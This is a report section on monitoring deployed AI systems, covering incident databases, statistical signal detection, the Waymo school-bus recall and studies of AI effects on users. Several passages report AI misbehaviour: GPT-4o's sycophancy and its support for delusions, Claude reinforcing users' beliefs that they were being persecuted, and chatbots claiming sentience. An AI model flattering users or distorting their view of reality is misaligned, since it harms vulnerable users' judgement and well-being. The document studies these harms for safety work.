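A user's intent is often unclear from the text alone. An old friend and a stalker could use the same words to ask for help finding someone's address. Anthropic needed information about the accounts to tell coordinated abuse from ordinary marketing in the search-engine keywords case.

Cluster names can make intent look clearer than it is. Clio's instructions to the model include a slight preference for names that clearly describe harmful behaviour. This helps staff find real harm, but Anthropic warns that ordinary legal guidance may end up under a label such as "uncredentialed legal advice". The questions researchers ask about conversations can cause similar errors. If a researcher asks what Claude did wrong in each conversation, Claude will find something wrong in every one unless the researcher lets it answer "nothing".

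These errors are hard to catch because the researchers can't read the conversations. The outside groups in the 2026 pilot tested their questions on WildChat, whose conversations they could read, but some questions that worked well there gave misleading results on Claude's traffic. Anthropic withheld all the answers to one of the Oxford group's questions because it strongly suspected that the wording had misled Claude. Anthropic advises researchers to use fixed categories to measure how common something is, and clusters to understand what each category contains. The 2024 accuracy figures cover only clusters based on topic, so they don't show how well Clio judges Claude's behaviour or a user's feelings.

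One provider's users can also differ a lot from another's. Chatterji and colleagues found that 4.2% of ChatGPT messages were about computer programming, which they compare with 33% of work-related Claude conversations in an earlier study. Part of the gap arises because the ChatGPT figure also covers messages unrelated to work. But even if all the programming messages had been for work, they would have made up only about 16% of ChatGPT's work messages at June 2025 proportions. Much of the remaining difference probably comes from who uses each product. If OpenAI had planned its monitoring around Claude's traffic, it would have paid too much attention to code and too little to personal advice.

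The studies also leave out people whose use may matter most for safety. Chatterji and colleagues excluded users who said they were under 18, users who weren't logged in, users who had opted out of training on their messages, and accounts that OpenAI had banned. Their results could therefore miss a harmful use popular with teenagers, or the activity that led to the bans. Anthropic's pilot left out business customers. Finding thousands of clusters doesn't show how many kinds of use a study has missed. Stein's count of public tools can include tools used by people who run open-weight models on their own machines and so appear in no provider's data, but it shows only what their agents could do.

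## Reports from users, affected people and outside observers

Even a large technology company learns of many faults only because someone reports them. Chen, Yan and colleagues (2025), in *An Empirical Study of Production Incidents in Generative AI Cloud Services*, analysed hundreds of thousands of incidents in Microsoft's generative AI services from June 2020 to February 2024, and the same number from its other cloud services. People reported 38.3% of the generative AI incidents but only 13.7% of the others.

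These people included Microsoft's own engineers as well as customers, so outsiders' share is below 38.3%. The records also leave out faults nobody noticed, so they don't show what share of all faults the monitors caught.

Users often reported bad answers from a service that was otherwise running normally. Among the severe incidents studied in detail, 10.7% involved poor answers, sometimes to very simple prompts. Another 3.8% involved content filters that let harmful text through or blocked harmless requests. A monitor that tracks failed requests and response times will miss these faults because the request succeeds. Monitors also missed faults partly because the services were immature. Of the generative AI services, 45.9% were still in development or preview, and many of their monitors were adapted from tools for other kinds of service.

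About 6.6% of the generative AI incidents that people reported were false alarms, compared with 11.0% of those that monitors raised. But engineers took longer to resolve the incidents that people reported. A monitor's alert often identifies the failing service and links to instructions, while a customer may know only that the answers have got worse. The study gives no detection times, so it can't show how long faults lasted before someone reported them.

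### What each channel catches

Microsoft's customers could tell that something was wrong and knew whom to contact, but someone who doesn't know that an AI system has harmed them can't report it. Each way of reporting a problem depends on a particular group of people noticing it and having a reason to report it.

| Channel | Likely to catch | Likely to miss |
|---|---|---|
| User complaints | Sudden changes and obvious errors | Errors users can't recognise, flattery they enjoy, harm to other people |
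| Staff reports | Faults in internal use and testing, and ignored warnings | Effects outside the company, and problems staff are afraid to raise |
| Researchers' flaw reports | Security holes and failures that others can reproduce | How often a flaw harms anyone |
| Journalists | Serious or striking cases, including harm to people who never used the system | Common minor harms, and events in places with few reporters |
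| Public incident databases | Similar cases at different companies | Cases that nobody has published or submitted |

Complaints can arrive early and still be hard to use. In August 2025, Anthropic could not at first tell reports of real faults in Claude from the usual variation in feedback. Researchers' reports are usually much more precise. Those who found EchoLeak, for example, could describe exactly how the attack on Microsoft's Copilot worked. But if several products share a flaw, a researcher who tells only one company leaves users of the others exposed.

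Staff may know the most about a system's problems, but they may also have the most to lose by reporting them. Companies also have reasons not to report. Matias and Zhang argue that New York's RAISE Act, which requires some developers to report serious incidents, gives some of them an incentive to avoid reporting. They recommend making reports less burdensome to file and setting strong standards for documenting and limiting conflicts of interest.

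### Counting incidents in the news

The AI Incident Database collects reports of harm and near misses, mostly from the media. Members of the public can submit reports, which editors review, and the editors also search for more cases. Reports about the same event share one incident number. These numbers had reached 1618 by the end of July 2026 (Atherton, 2026, *AI Incident Roundup*).

The database added 148 incidents between May and July, up from 109 in the three months before. The increase is weak evidence that AI was doing more harm. At least 15 of the 148 concern Kosovo, because Atherton, an editor at the database, noticed reports of AI-generated media around an election there and searched back through the local press. Another new entry concerns an alleged wrongful arrest in June 2021. Atherton warns readers not to treat such clusters as a measure of how often harm occurs. The search was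 still worthwhile because it preserved cases that foreign media had mostly ignored.

The OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, runs a more automated monitor that draws on a large database of news articles and can link several articles to the same event. In September 2026, it listed about 17,629 incidents and hazards, nearly 11 times as many as the AI Incident Database. Its entries include news about possible dangers, such as a warning by China's spy chief about AI and national security, so the higher count doesn't mean it had found 11 times as much harm.

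A third project, MIT's AI Incident Tracker, uses language models to classify the AI Incident Database's reports by cause, type of harm and severity. It doesn't collect its own incidents, so adding its total to the database's would count the same events twice. *AI Incident Tracker June 2026 Update* (MIT AI Risk Initiative, 2026) describes a pilot in which two experts independently classified 10 incidents. Their agreement on severity was only 0.31, on a scale where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. If experts disagree this much, a small change in the share of incidents rated severe may not reflect a real change. With revised instructions, Claude Opus 4.6 agreed with the experts' final labels at least as well as the experts had agreed with each other. This is encouraging but tentative, because the team revised the instructions using the same 10 incidents.

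All three projects therefore depend heavily on what journalists choose to cover. They also lack a denominator, the number of times people used AI systems and could have come to harm. Booth (2026) reported in TIME that incidents in the AI Incident Database rose by 50% a year from 2022 to 2024, and that the first 10 months of 2025 had already passed the 2024 total. If AI use tripled in a year when reports rose by 50%, reports per use would halve. The OECD finds that incidents have fallen as a share of all news about AI, but that share could easily fall without AI becoming safer if journalists wrote more about new products and share prices.

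### Finding a signal in voluntary reports

For decades, drug regulators have relied on doctors and patients to voluntarily report suspected side effects. The regulator may not know how many people took the drug, or how many had the side effect without reporting it. A single report rarely proves that the drug was the cause, since people also fall ill for other reasons, so regulators look for patterns across many reports. *Aggregated Individual Reporting for Post-Deployment Evaluation* (2025) finds that many reporting systems in other fields were not designed to combine reports in this way and seem to have had little impact beyond the individual reports.

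The proportional reporting ratio (PRR), a widely used method, compares reports with other reports instead of with the number of users. Suppose a public website receives 10,000 complaints about AI assistants in a month, and an analyst wants to know whether the example assistant gives dangerous medication advice unusually often.

| Reports about | Dangerous medication advice | Any other problem | Total |
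|---|---|---|---|
| The example assistant | a = 40 | b = 360 | 400 |
| All other assistants | c = 240 | d = 9,360 | 9,600 |

The ratio is

PRR = [a/(a + b)] / [c/(c + d)] = (40/400)/(240/9,600) = 10%/2.5% = 4.

Medication advice makes up four times as large a share of complaints about the example assistant as of complaints about its competitors, which is a proportional reporting ratio (PRR) of 4. A common rule in drug safety treats a result as a signal if there are at least three reports, the PRR is at least 2, and the chi-squared value is at least 4. Chance alone would produce a chi-squared value that high a little less than one time in 20. Here the value is about 79, so chance is a very unlikely explanation.

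The PRR depends on how many other complaints the assistant receives, so a PRR of 4 doesn't mean that the assistant is four times as dangerous. Suppose 200 of the 360 other complaints were about a billing fault, and the provider had fixed it before the month began. Medication advice would then make up 40 of 200 complaints, or 20%, and the PRR would be 8, even though the advice was the same. The method also can't reveal a fault that all assistants share equally, because the PRR would be about 1.

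Under-reporting does little damage if it is even across problems and assistants. If people had reported every problem half as often, all four numbers would halve and the PRR would still be 4. Uneven under-reporting is much worse. Suppose the example assistant tells users that its answers are not medical advice, so those who follow a bad answer tend to blame themselves, and only 10 of the 40 complain. The PRR falls to 1.1, so the signal disappears.

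Publicity can create a false signal. Suppose instead that medication advice accounts for 10 of the 400 complaints about the example assistant, the same 2.5% as for its competitors. Then a newspaper reports that the assistant told a user to double a dose, and 40 more people remember something similar and file complaints. The PRR jumps from 1 to 4.5, although the assistant hasn't changed.

Publicity about a different problem can hide a real signal. If the original 40 complaints about medication advice arrive in the same month as a widely reported outage that brings in another 1,200 complaints, they make up 40 of 1,600, which is 2.5% again, and the PRR is 1.

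An analyst can repeat the calculation using only complaints from before the news story, or without those about the outage. But the best next step after a signal is to look at different evidence. The provider could have pharmacists check a random sample of recent answers about medication, which would give an error rate that doesn't depend on who chooses to complain.

### Detecting harm to a particular group

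A system can work well for most people and badly for a small group, whose members may not know that others have had the same experience. Dai, Gradu and colleagues (2025), in *From Individual Experience to Collective Evidence*, propose using individual reports about a single system to find such groups. Their method tests whether a group makes up a larger share of the reports than of the people the system affects.

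If people over 50 make up 20% of the job applicants in the earlier example but 35% of those who report an unfair rejection, they are over-represented among the reports by a factor of 35/20, or 1.75. This could mean that the software treats older applicants worse, or that older applicants are more willing to complain.

To separate these explanations, Dai and colleagues compare the number of reports per person harmed in the group with the number in the whole population. If the group's rate is at most *b* times the population's, and the group is over-represented in the reports by a factor of at least β, then the group's risk of harm is at least β/*b* times the average. With β = 1.75 and *b* = 1.25, the risk is at least 1.4 times the average. If *b* is also 1.75, the lower limit is 1, and the reports are no longer evidence of unequal treatment.

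The conclusion therefore depends heavily on b, which an investigator can't determine from the reports but could estimate by surveying applicants, including those who didn't complain.

The method can also estimate how common harm is within the group, but this requires stronger assumptions. Suppose group members report at 1.5 times the population average. If unharmed members report at the average rate and harmed members at twice that rate, then half the group must have been harmed, because 1.5 is halfway between 1 and 2.

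Reports arrive one at a time, so Dai and colleagues use anytime-valid tests, like those described earlier for error rates, which let an analyst check after every report. They also correct for the number of groups tested. Otherwise, in a search through hundreds of combinations of age, sex and region, some groups would almost certainly look badly treated by chance. On data about mortgage decisions and vaccine side effects, the method found groups already known to suffer more harm, using only a fraction of the data that researchers had originally used.

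This method would be harder to apply to a general-purpose assistant, because it requires each group's share of the people affected, and a chatbot provider knows much less about its users than a lender knows about its applicants. Publicity is again a problem, because a campaign that encourages one group to report would raise that group's b. An analyst also could not use the method on the news-based databases, because they collect notable events rather than individual people's experiences of one system.

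### Waymo cars and Austin's school buses

In Texas, drivers must stop for a school bus that is flashing its red lights while picking up or dropping off children. In the autumn of 2025, outsiders documented Waymo's driverless taxis breaking this rule.

Waymo's filing with the US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration, *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), traces the fault to a software release dated 20 August that changed how its cars predicted what other road users would do. The cars had a feature that kept them from blocking buses and other priority vehicles. After the release, a car that had stopped for a school bus could classify itself as blocking the bus and drive on.

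In September, the Atlanta television station WXIA aired a video of a Waymo car driving around a stopped school bus. NHTSA opened an investigation in October and cited a media report as the reason, according to WBHM's *Waymo will recall software after its self-driving cars passed stopped school buses*.

The school district in Austin discovered violations only after the Atlanta case prompted it to review footage from the cameras on its own buses. The violations went back weeks, to the first week of school in August. In FOX 7 Austin's *Waymo's self-driving vehicles pass Austin ISD school buses at least 20 times*, an assistant chief of the district's police said that bus drivers had not reported any of them.

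According to the recall report, Waymo's own field monitoring also identified an event on 22 September, in which a car slowed to 5 miles an hour for a bus and then passed it. Waymo only later determined that this was the first known case of the fault. Its engineers identified the behaviour in October, while analysing a rise in such events. So outsiders made the problem public first, but it isn't clear that they were the first to notice it. Atlanta's schools recorded violations as early as May, according to Education Week (2026), but those must have had a different cause if Waymo is right that the fault arrived with the August release.

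The dispute then moved to whether Waymo had fixed the problem:

- On 5 November, Waymo assured the district that software updates were in place. The company was still installing them, and finished on 17 November.
- On 20 November, the district sent a letter, Austin ISD's *Continuing Violations of Texas Transportation Code § 545.066 and Austin City Code* (2025), listing 19 violations, five of them after Waymo's assurance. It demanded that Waymo stop driving at the times when children travel to and from school. Waymo refused.
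- On 10 December, Waymo filed a recall covering 3,067 vehicles, all of which already had the new software.
- On 23 January 2026, the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates transport accidents, opened its own investigation. By then the district had documented 23 violations.
- In November 2026, NHTSA opened an inquiry into whether the fix was adequate. Most of the incidents it had identified took place after Waymo said that all the cars had the fix, according to Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026).

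The five violations in the district's letter are weak evidence that the fix failed. The latest took place on 14 November, when some cars may still have been running the old software. Incidents after 17 November are much stronger evidence, but they may not all have the same cause.

NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026) describes an incident from 12 January. A Waymo car stopped for a school bus and prompted a remote assistant to say whether the bus had active signals. The assistant wrongly answered "No", and the car drove past. A change to how the software treats priority vehicles would not prevent the assistant's mistake. If the bus's cameras had not recorded the stop arms, Waymo might have thought that asking a person had worked as a safeguard.

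The cameras provided an independent check on Waymo's fix, but they don't show how the cars compare with human drivers. In the January incident, five other vehicles passed the same bus. NHTSA estimated in October 2025 that Waymo's cars drove about two million miles a week, but a fair comparison would require knowing how often they met a stopped school bus. Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the Software Fix* (2026) reports Waymo's statement that it has received no citations since March 2026. That is a good sign, but NHTSA is still investigating.

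### Learning from near misses

None of the cases covered by Waymo's recall involved a collision. If an incident were defined as requiring actual harm, nobody would have had to count these cases, and the problem might not have been recorded until a child was injured.

The aviation industry learned this lesson from a crash in December 1974, when TWA Flight 514 descended too early on its approach to Washington Dulles airport and hit a mountain, killing all 92 people on board. A United Airlines crew had narrowly avoided the same mistake on the same approach about six weeks earlier. United had warned its own pilots, but the warning had not reached TWA's.

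In 1976, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), the US aviation regulator, and NASA set up the Aviation Safety Reporting System. Pilots, air traffic controllers and others send reports of unsafe situations to NASA, which cannot punish them. NASA removes the names before sharing what it learns. If a pilot unintentionally breaks a rule and reports it within 10 days, the FAA will generally not impose a penalty. The protection doesn't cover crimes or accidents.

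An AI provider could learn about a fault much sooner by studying near misses as well as actual harm. Suppose a coding agent's mistakes destroy a customer's data about once a year, and permission checks stop another 50 similar mistakes a year. A provider that also studies the near misses has about one case a week to learn from instead of one a year, and might find the cause before anyone loses data. Near misses also show which safeguards are preventing harm. In this example, removing the permission checks to make the agent faster could lead to about 50 more data losses a year.

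Collecting near misses can also overwhelm the people who review them. A pilot has to decide that an event is worth writing up, which filters out most trivial ones, but a program can record every blocked action by an AI agent as a near miss. If a provider's checks block 100,000 actions a day and each takes five minutes to review, the provider would need more than 1,000 full-time reviewers. Sidhu and colleagues warn that the number of alerts already burdens the people who check them. They leave open whether repeated occurrences of one failure should count as one incident or many.

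Grouping similar cases would solve much of the problem. Suppose 99,000 of the blocked actions fall into 200 recurring patterns. Reviewers could read five examples of each pattern and all 1,000 of the remaining cases. That is 2,000 reviews a day, or work for about 21 people. Reviewers would still miss some serious cases inside large groups of routine ones, as can happen when Clio clusters conversations.

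Ranking near misses by what prevented the harm would also help. If the shop's agent tries to send a refund to the wrong customer and a name check stops it, the safeguard worked as designed. If the refund fails only because that customer has closed their bank account, the next mistaken refund will probably go through, so reviewers should look at that case first.

The number of reported near misses is a poor measure of safety. A company may receive more reports because its agents have become worse or because its staff have become more willing to report problems. If it rewards the teams that report the fewest, it will get fewer reports whether or not its agents improve.

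## Detecting slow effects on people and society

People can report an accident or a near miss because it happens at a particular moment. Someone who becomes a little lonelier over two years of using an assistant has no such moment to report and may never connect the change with the assistant. Rao and colleagues list this as a gap in incident reporting, since a harm spread across thousands of people can be impossible to observe in any one of them.

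Lost skills are hard to see while people use an AI assistant, because its help makes up for what they can no longer do well themselves. To find out whether students who use it for every essay are becoming worse writers, someone has to test them without it and compare their results with those of students who used it less.

Researchers have no agreed measure of emotional reliance. Hours of use are easy to log but are a poor substitute. *Always Want to Use it for Everything* (2026) compared existing questionnaires on AI dependence with young adults' own accounts. The two did not always match, particularly on measures based on time.

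Detecting a small unfair difference takes a lot of data. Suppose hiring software recommends 50% of male applicants and 49% of equally qualified female applicants. If a million women apply in a year, about 10,000 of them lose a recommendation. To have an 80% chance of detecting the gap at the usual 5% significance level, an analyst would need decisions on about 39,000 men and 39,000 women. An employer with 1,000 applicants a year would take 78 years to collect that many decisions, but someone with the records of 80 such employers could collect them in one year.

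### The GPT-4o flattery episode

In April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT. The new version flattered users and agreed with them too readily, which researchers call sycophancy. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the model also validated users' doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act impulsively.

The update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial on their own, including ones meant to make better use of memory, user feedback and recent data. Training scored the model's answers and made it more likely to write answers like those that scored well. OpenAI had added a score based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. The company believes the changes together weakened the influence of the main score, which had been limiting flattery.

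The new version generally did well in OpenAI's standard tests and in an A/B test, in which a small number of users tried it and OpenAI looked at their ratings, preferences and usage. Some expert testers said the model felt slightly off, but nobody explicitly flagged sycophancy, and the release process included no test for it. OpenAI went with the users' ratings over the testers' impressions.

An A/B test normally assigns users at random, so it can be good evidence that an update makes people press thumbs-up more often, but that result doesn't show whether the answers are good for them.

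The rest happened within a week:

- On Thursday, 24 April, OpenAI began releasing the update. It finished the next day.
- Over the weekend, the company watched early usage and feedback. VentureBeat's *OpenAI rolls back ChatGPT’s sycophancy and explains what went wrong* (2025) describes widespread reports that the model praised almost any idea and even supported delusions. Users, AI experts and former executives all raised concerns.
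- By Sunday, OpenAI had concluded that something was wrong. Late that night it changed the system prompt to reduce the flattery.
- On Monday, 28 April, it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

People noticed the change quickly because it was abrupt and they could compare the model with the version they had used a few days earlier. If the same shift had come in twenty small updates over a year, each version would have seemed much like the last. In its first explanation, quoted in Willison (2025), OpenAI said it had "focused too much on short-term feedback" and had not fully considered how people's use changes over time.

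OpenAI then began adding sycophancy tests to its release process. It also promised to block a launch over problems with a model's behaviour even when A/B tests look good. In October 2025, it added emotional reliance and mental health emergencies other than suicide to its standard safety tests. These tests use deliberately difficult cases, and OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* warns that their error rates do not represent those in ordinary traffic.

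### Counting users in distress

To estimate how many people show signs of distress when using ChatGPT, OpenAI wrote detailed guides to those signs, had outside experts review its definitions, and looked for the signs in ChatGPT's traffic. The table gives the results from *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025). The last column assumes 800 million weekly users, roughly the number ChatGPT had at the time.

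| Possible sign | Share of users in a week | Share of messages | Number of users in a week |
|---|---|---|---|
| Psychosis or mania | 0.07% | 0.01% | 560,000 |
| Suicidal planning or intent | 0.15% | 0.05% | 1.2 million |
| Heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT | 0.15% | 0.03% | 1.2 million |

The groups overlap, so adding them up would count some people twice. For suicide, the share of users covers only explicit signs of planning or intent, while the share of messages also covers implicit signs and suicidal thoughts.

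When a sign is this rare, a tiny error rate can change the estimate a lot. Suppose a detector finds 80% of the users who show signs of psychosis or mania, and flags 0.07% of all users. If it wrongly flags 0.03% of users without those signs, the true share is (0.07 − 0.03)/0.8, or 0.05%. If it wrongly flags 0.06%, the true share is only about 0.01%. OpenAI acknowledges that it has to tolerate some false positives and that its estimates may change substantially, but it gives no error rates in its announcement.

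A weekly figure also doesn't show how many people are affected over a longer period. The yearly share of people who show emotional attachment could be anywhere from 0.15%, if they are the same people every week, to 7.8%, if they are different people each week. And the estimates count everyone who shows signs of distress, whatever the cause. Many people would have been in crisis without ChatGPT, and some probably turned to it because they were in crisis.

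OpenAI also estimated that its newest model gave undesirable responses in such conversations 65% to 80% less often. The improvement is probably real, since clinicians who compared the new model with GPT-4o also preferred it, although they agreed with one another on only 71% to 77% of ratings. However, OpenAI's figures measure only the model's responses, not whether users fared better afterwards.

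### Harmful patterns in 1.5 million conversations

*Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) looked for subtler harm in 1.5 million Claude conversations from one week in December 2025. It examined how often Claude might distort a user's view of reality, replace the user's moral judgement with its own, or take over personal decisions. A small model discarded conversations with little relevance, such as purely technical ones, and a larger model rated the rest on a four-level scale from "none" to "severe". The team used Clio's clustering method to find common patterns without reading private conversations.

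About one conversation in 1,300 (0.076%) had severe potential to distort the user's view of reality. At that rate, the example assistant would have 7,600 such conversations a day. In one group of conversations, Claude treated technical glitches and chance events as proof that someone was persecuting the user. In another, users sent Claude's words to partners or relatives and regretted it.

About 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle received moderate or severe ratings, compared with less than 1% of those about software. A provider with limited time for review could therefore learn more by sampling personal conversations.

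The larger model's ratings fell within one level of human ratings more than 95% of the time. This is a lenient test, because a rater who always answered "mild" would be within one level of every rating except "severe". So the exact rates of severe cases are less certain than the large sample suggests.

Sharma and colleagues also examined conversations on which users had given feedback between late 2024 and late 2025. The share with moderate or severe ratings rose, especially after May 2025. The rise may reflect the new Claude models released around then, a change in who gave feedback, or greater trust in AI among users. Users gave the conversations rated moderate or severe a thumbs-up more often than average, the same problem that misled OpenAI with GPT-4o.

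Privacy rules limited the team to single conversations, so they could not tell whether anyone became more dependent over several months. They found signs that a user had adopted a distorted belief in 0.048% of conversations. The true figure may well be higher, since a person who realises the mistake a month later has little reason to tell Claude.

### Separating cause from coincidence

To learn whether an assistant changes people, researchers have to estimate what would have happened to them without it. A cohort study does this by following the same people over time and comparing those who use the system more with those who use it less. *Living with AI Companions* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 1,182 users of Character.AI, a service for chatting with invented characters, and surveyed 439 of them again about a year later. People who used the chatbots intensively at first tended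 to continue, and those who used them more at the second survey tended to have lower well-being. Heavier users also spent less time with other people in person, and this statistically explained most of the link between use and well-being.

This is consistent with chatbots displacing human company. But the researchers measured time with other people only in the second survey, so people who had lost company may instead have turned to chatbots. The heaviest users were less likely to return for that survey, and a statistical correction can only partly make up for their absence. The researchers also had no information about how Character.AI had changed its models or rules during the year. They paid participants only about $9,100 in total, but collecting the data took 20 months.

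A staggered release gives researchers a comparison group without asking anyone to stop using the system. Suppose the example assistant's provider introduces a long-term memory in Spain in January and in Portugal in July, and surveys users in both countries in December and June. On a 100-point scale, average loneliness rises from 40 to 43 in Spain and from 42 to 44 in Portugal. The estimated effect of the memory is

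(43 − 40) − (44 − 42) = 1 point.

Subtracting Portugal's rise removes the influence of anything that affected both countries equally. The estimate is wrong if something else happened only in Spain, such as a wave of layoffs. Using many regions and choosing their order at random makes such an error less likely.

Many companies already release features gradually, so comparing users who have a feature with users who don't can take little extra work. The provider has to survey users before the release and hold the feature back from some of them for long enough to see a difference. The comparison ends once those users get the feature too. Six months may be enough to detect a change in how often people use the assistant, but it is too short to detect the loss of a skill that fades over three years.

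Randomised trials are the most reliable of these designs because chance decides who gets which treatment, so the groups should otherwise be alike. Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction*, paid 625 American ChatGPT users to give up AI assistants, one group for 14 days and the other for one day. A browser extension blocked 36 AI services and checked whether people had sent ChatGPT messages from another device.

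Compared with the one-day group, the 14-day group became less lonely by 0.10 standard deviations, a small effect. (A standard deviation measures how much scores vary between people.) Two weeks after the trial ended, the difference was 0.16. The 14-day group also saw more people in person, even though most participants had used ChatGPT mainly for practical tasks. Some said they had asked friends or colleagues for help instead of AI. The effect was larger among people who had been using ChatGPT for longer, but daily hours of use made no difference. This is another reason not to rely on hours of use as a measure of harm.

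The trial has weaknesses too. Participants knew which group they were in, and some may have expected to feel better. About 14% of the 14-day group and 26% of the one-day group left before the final survey. Everyone had agreed to give up AI for $40 a week, so the people who depend on it most probably didn't take part. If everyone had finished and followed the rules, payments would have come to about $40,000, over four times as much as in the cohort study. But each person took part for only five weeks.

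Small effects also require large trials. A simple comparison of two groups needs about 3,100 people to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference of 0.10 standard deviations. Zhao and colleagues needed fewer partly because they surveyed each person several times. *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (2026) describes a trial in which 183 people either chatted with an AI companion or played word games every day for 21 days. The companion had no detectable overall effect on loneliness, but a trial of that size would probably have missed an effect of 0.10 standard deviations. The trial also tested giving people a new chatbot for three weeks, which is not the reverse of taking away an assistant they have used for years.

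### Young workers and the limits of good data

Researchers can't randomly assign generative AI to countries, so they mostly rely on observational data to study its effects on jobs. In *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026) used payroll records covering 3.5 to 5 million American workers a month and ranked occupations by how much of the work AI could affect. Between November 2022, when ChatGPT came out, and June 2026, employment of 22- to 25-year-olds fell by about 11% in the most exposed two fifths of occupations and grew by about 10% in the rest. Their employment in the exposed occupations was therefore about 19% lower than if it had grown as fast as in the others.

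Experienced workers showed no comparable gap, and the gap among young workers came mainly from less hiring. It kept widening long after interest rates peaked, remained when the researchers left out technology firms, and was concentrated in occupations where people use AI mainly to automate tasks. These patterns make AI a plausible cause. But the gap shrank when the researchers accounted for education, some of the divergence began before ChatGPT, and the gap was larger in the payroll records than in national surveys. The researchers call their findings descriptive.

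With millions of records, chance is an unlikely explanation for the gap. But adding more workers to the data would not show whether AI caused it, because the economy changed in other ways at about the same time. Remote work is another possible cause. Dobson (2026), in *Is it AI or is it remote work that’s spiking youth unemployment?*, reports research suggesting that working from home makes employers less willing to hire young people. The American gap remained after Brynjolfsson and colleagues accounted for remote work, so remote work is unlikely to be the whole explanation.

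Studies from other countries have produced different results. Örebro University's *Generative AI is making it harder for young people* (2026) describes a Swedish study which found that young people were having more difficulty getting jobs in AI-related fields while employment among older workers was rising. The study attributes the overall decline in job advertisements mainly to a weaker economy. In Norway, 35% of workers used generative AI at work in 2025, the highest share in Europe, but researchers who tried three methods found no evidence that AI made young workers particularly vulnerable, according to Norwegian SciTech News' *AI is not displacing young job seekers yet* (2026).

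Even within Canada, the answer depends on the measure. In *Canadian employment trends in the era of generative artificial intelligence*, a Statistics Canada study, Mehdi and Frenette (2026) found that employment had generally grown in jobs both more and less exposed to AI. They could not say whether recent trends came from AI, the end of the pandemic, population changes or trade tensions. A later Statistics Canada study, covered in MoneySense's *Little evidence AI is to blame for decline in youth hiring*, found little evidence that AI had caused a decline in youth hiring. Youth hiring had also fallen in jobs with little exposure to AI.

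However, researchers at the Bank of Canada found that unemployed people had more trouble getting work in occupations highly exposed to AI. According to The Logic, the gap in job-finding rates between the most and least exposed workers grew from 2.2 percentage points in 2015–2019 to 13.9 in 2025, while workers left or lost their jobs at about the same rate. These findings are compatible because total employment can keep growing while newcomers find it harder to get hired.

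Comparing firms that adopted AI with firms that did not comes closer to a staggered release. AI World summarises a study by Lichtinger and Hosseini Maasoum, who followed 285,000 firms and found that junior hiring slowed sharply from early 2023 in those that adopted generative AI. But firms choose when to adopt, and those that expect to need fewer juniors may adopt sooner. Firms also affect each other. If a call centre that uses AI wins customers from a rival that doesn't, and the rival stops hiring juniors too, the comparison could show no difference even though AI had cut jobs at both.

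Hiring fell without a rise in job losses in both the American and Canadian data, which is some evidence of a shared cause. AI may well be part of that cause, but the Norwegian result and the earlier trends are good reasons not to attribute the whole 19% to AI.

### Who should do the measuring

Providers could run many studies of this kind more cheaply than anyone else. They control when each user gets a new feature, and their records don't depend on people's memories. Zhao and colleagues had to build their own software to check who was using ChatGPT, and only 326 of the 625 participants shared their usage records at the end. The 14-day group said they were still using AI less than the other group, but the shared ChatGPT records showed no significant difference. Keeping the work inside the company also means fewer people handle conversations about suicide or a failing marriage.

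The case for outside researchers rests mainly on incentives. Participants in the NIST workshops said that some organisations have reasons to withhold information that is useful to society but unwelcome to them. A provider that earns more when people use its assistant more may not want to find out that they would be happier using it less. The provider also defines what it measures, and nobody outside OpenAI can check its estimate that 0.15% of users show heightened attachment without access to ChatGPT conversations.

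Researchers without access to companies' chat logs have to rely on volunteers. *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (2026) examined conversations donated by people who said a chatbot had harmed them. In every case, the chatbot had misrepresented its abilities or claimed to be sentient. *DelusionEval* (2026) built a test from the transcripts of 18 people who reported delusional spirals, in which a chatbot and its user keep reinforcing a false belief. It found that current chatbots still behave in ways linked to such spirals. Donated conversations are well suited to studying how this kind of harm develops, but they can't show how common it is, because people whom the chatbot had not harmed had no reason to take part.

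Some providers already cooperate with outsiders. *The User-In-Context Framework* (2026) describes a four-week randomised experiment by the MIT Media Lab and OpenAI, which found that the type of conversation and the use of text or voice influenced emotional dependence. The Stanford team used data published by Anthropic to identify the occupations in which people use AI mainly to automate tasks. Both studies depended on a company's willingness to take part.

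In a stronger arrangement, an outside team would publish its questions and planned analysis in advance, and the provider would randomly delay a feature for some of the users who had agreed to take part. The outside team would survey the participants itself, and the provider would supply only each participant's group, model version and total use. Nobody outside the company would have to read a conversation, and the provider could not quietly drop an unwelcome result.

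Such studies would still be slow. One participant in the NIST workshops complained that an organisation can take months to approve even a study that is exempt from the usual review of research on people. A two-year study would also outlast several versions of the model, so researchers would need to know which version each person had used, and when, to judge whether the results still applied to the current one.

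## From alert to response, and how long detection has taken

An alert reduces harm only if someone acts on it, and people can act faster if they have already decided how to respond. In the online shop, the analyst who spotted the wrong refunds might need another two hours to switch off the agent's ability to issue refunds. It might take five minutes if the shop had already agreed who could do that and how.

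### What to settle before an alert arrives

Severity levels tell staff which alerts can wait. The shop could use three:

| Level | Example | Response |
|---|---|---|
| High | The agent is sending refunds to the wrong customers. | The person on duty stops refunds within 15 minutes, then looks for the cause. |
| Medium | A wrong refund failed only because the recipient had closed their account. | An analyst investigates the same day. |
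| Low | The name check stopped a wrong refund, as intended. | An analyst reads a sample of such cases every week. |

These levels depend on how bad the harm could be and whether it is still going on, rather than on its cause, because the person who receives the alert usually doesn't know the cause yet.

High-level alerts should go to one named person, because people who share an inbox can each assume that someone else is dealing with an alert. Keeping one person on duty around the clock takes 168 hours a week, which is more than four full-time employees can cover, so a small deployer may have to pay its supplier to handle alerts or have a program stop the agent automatically.

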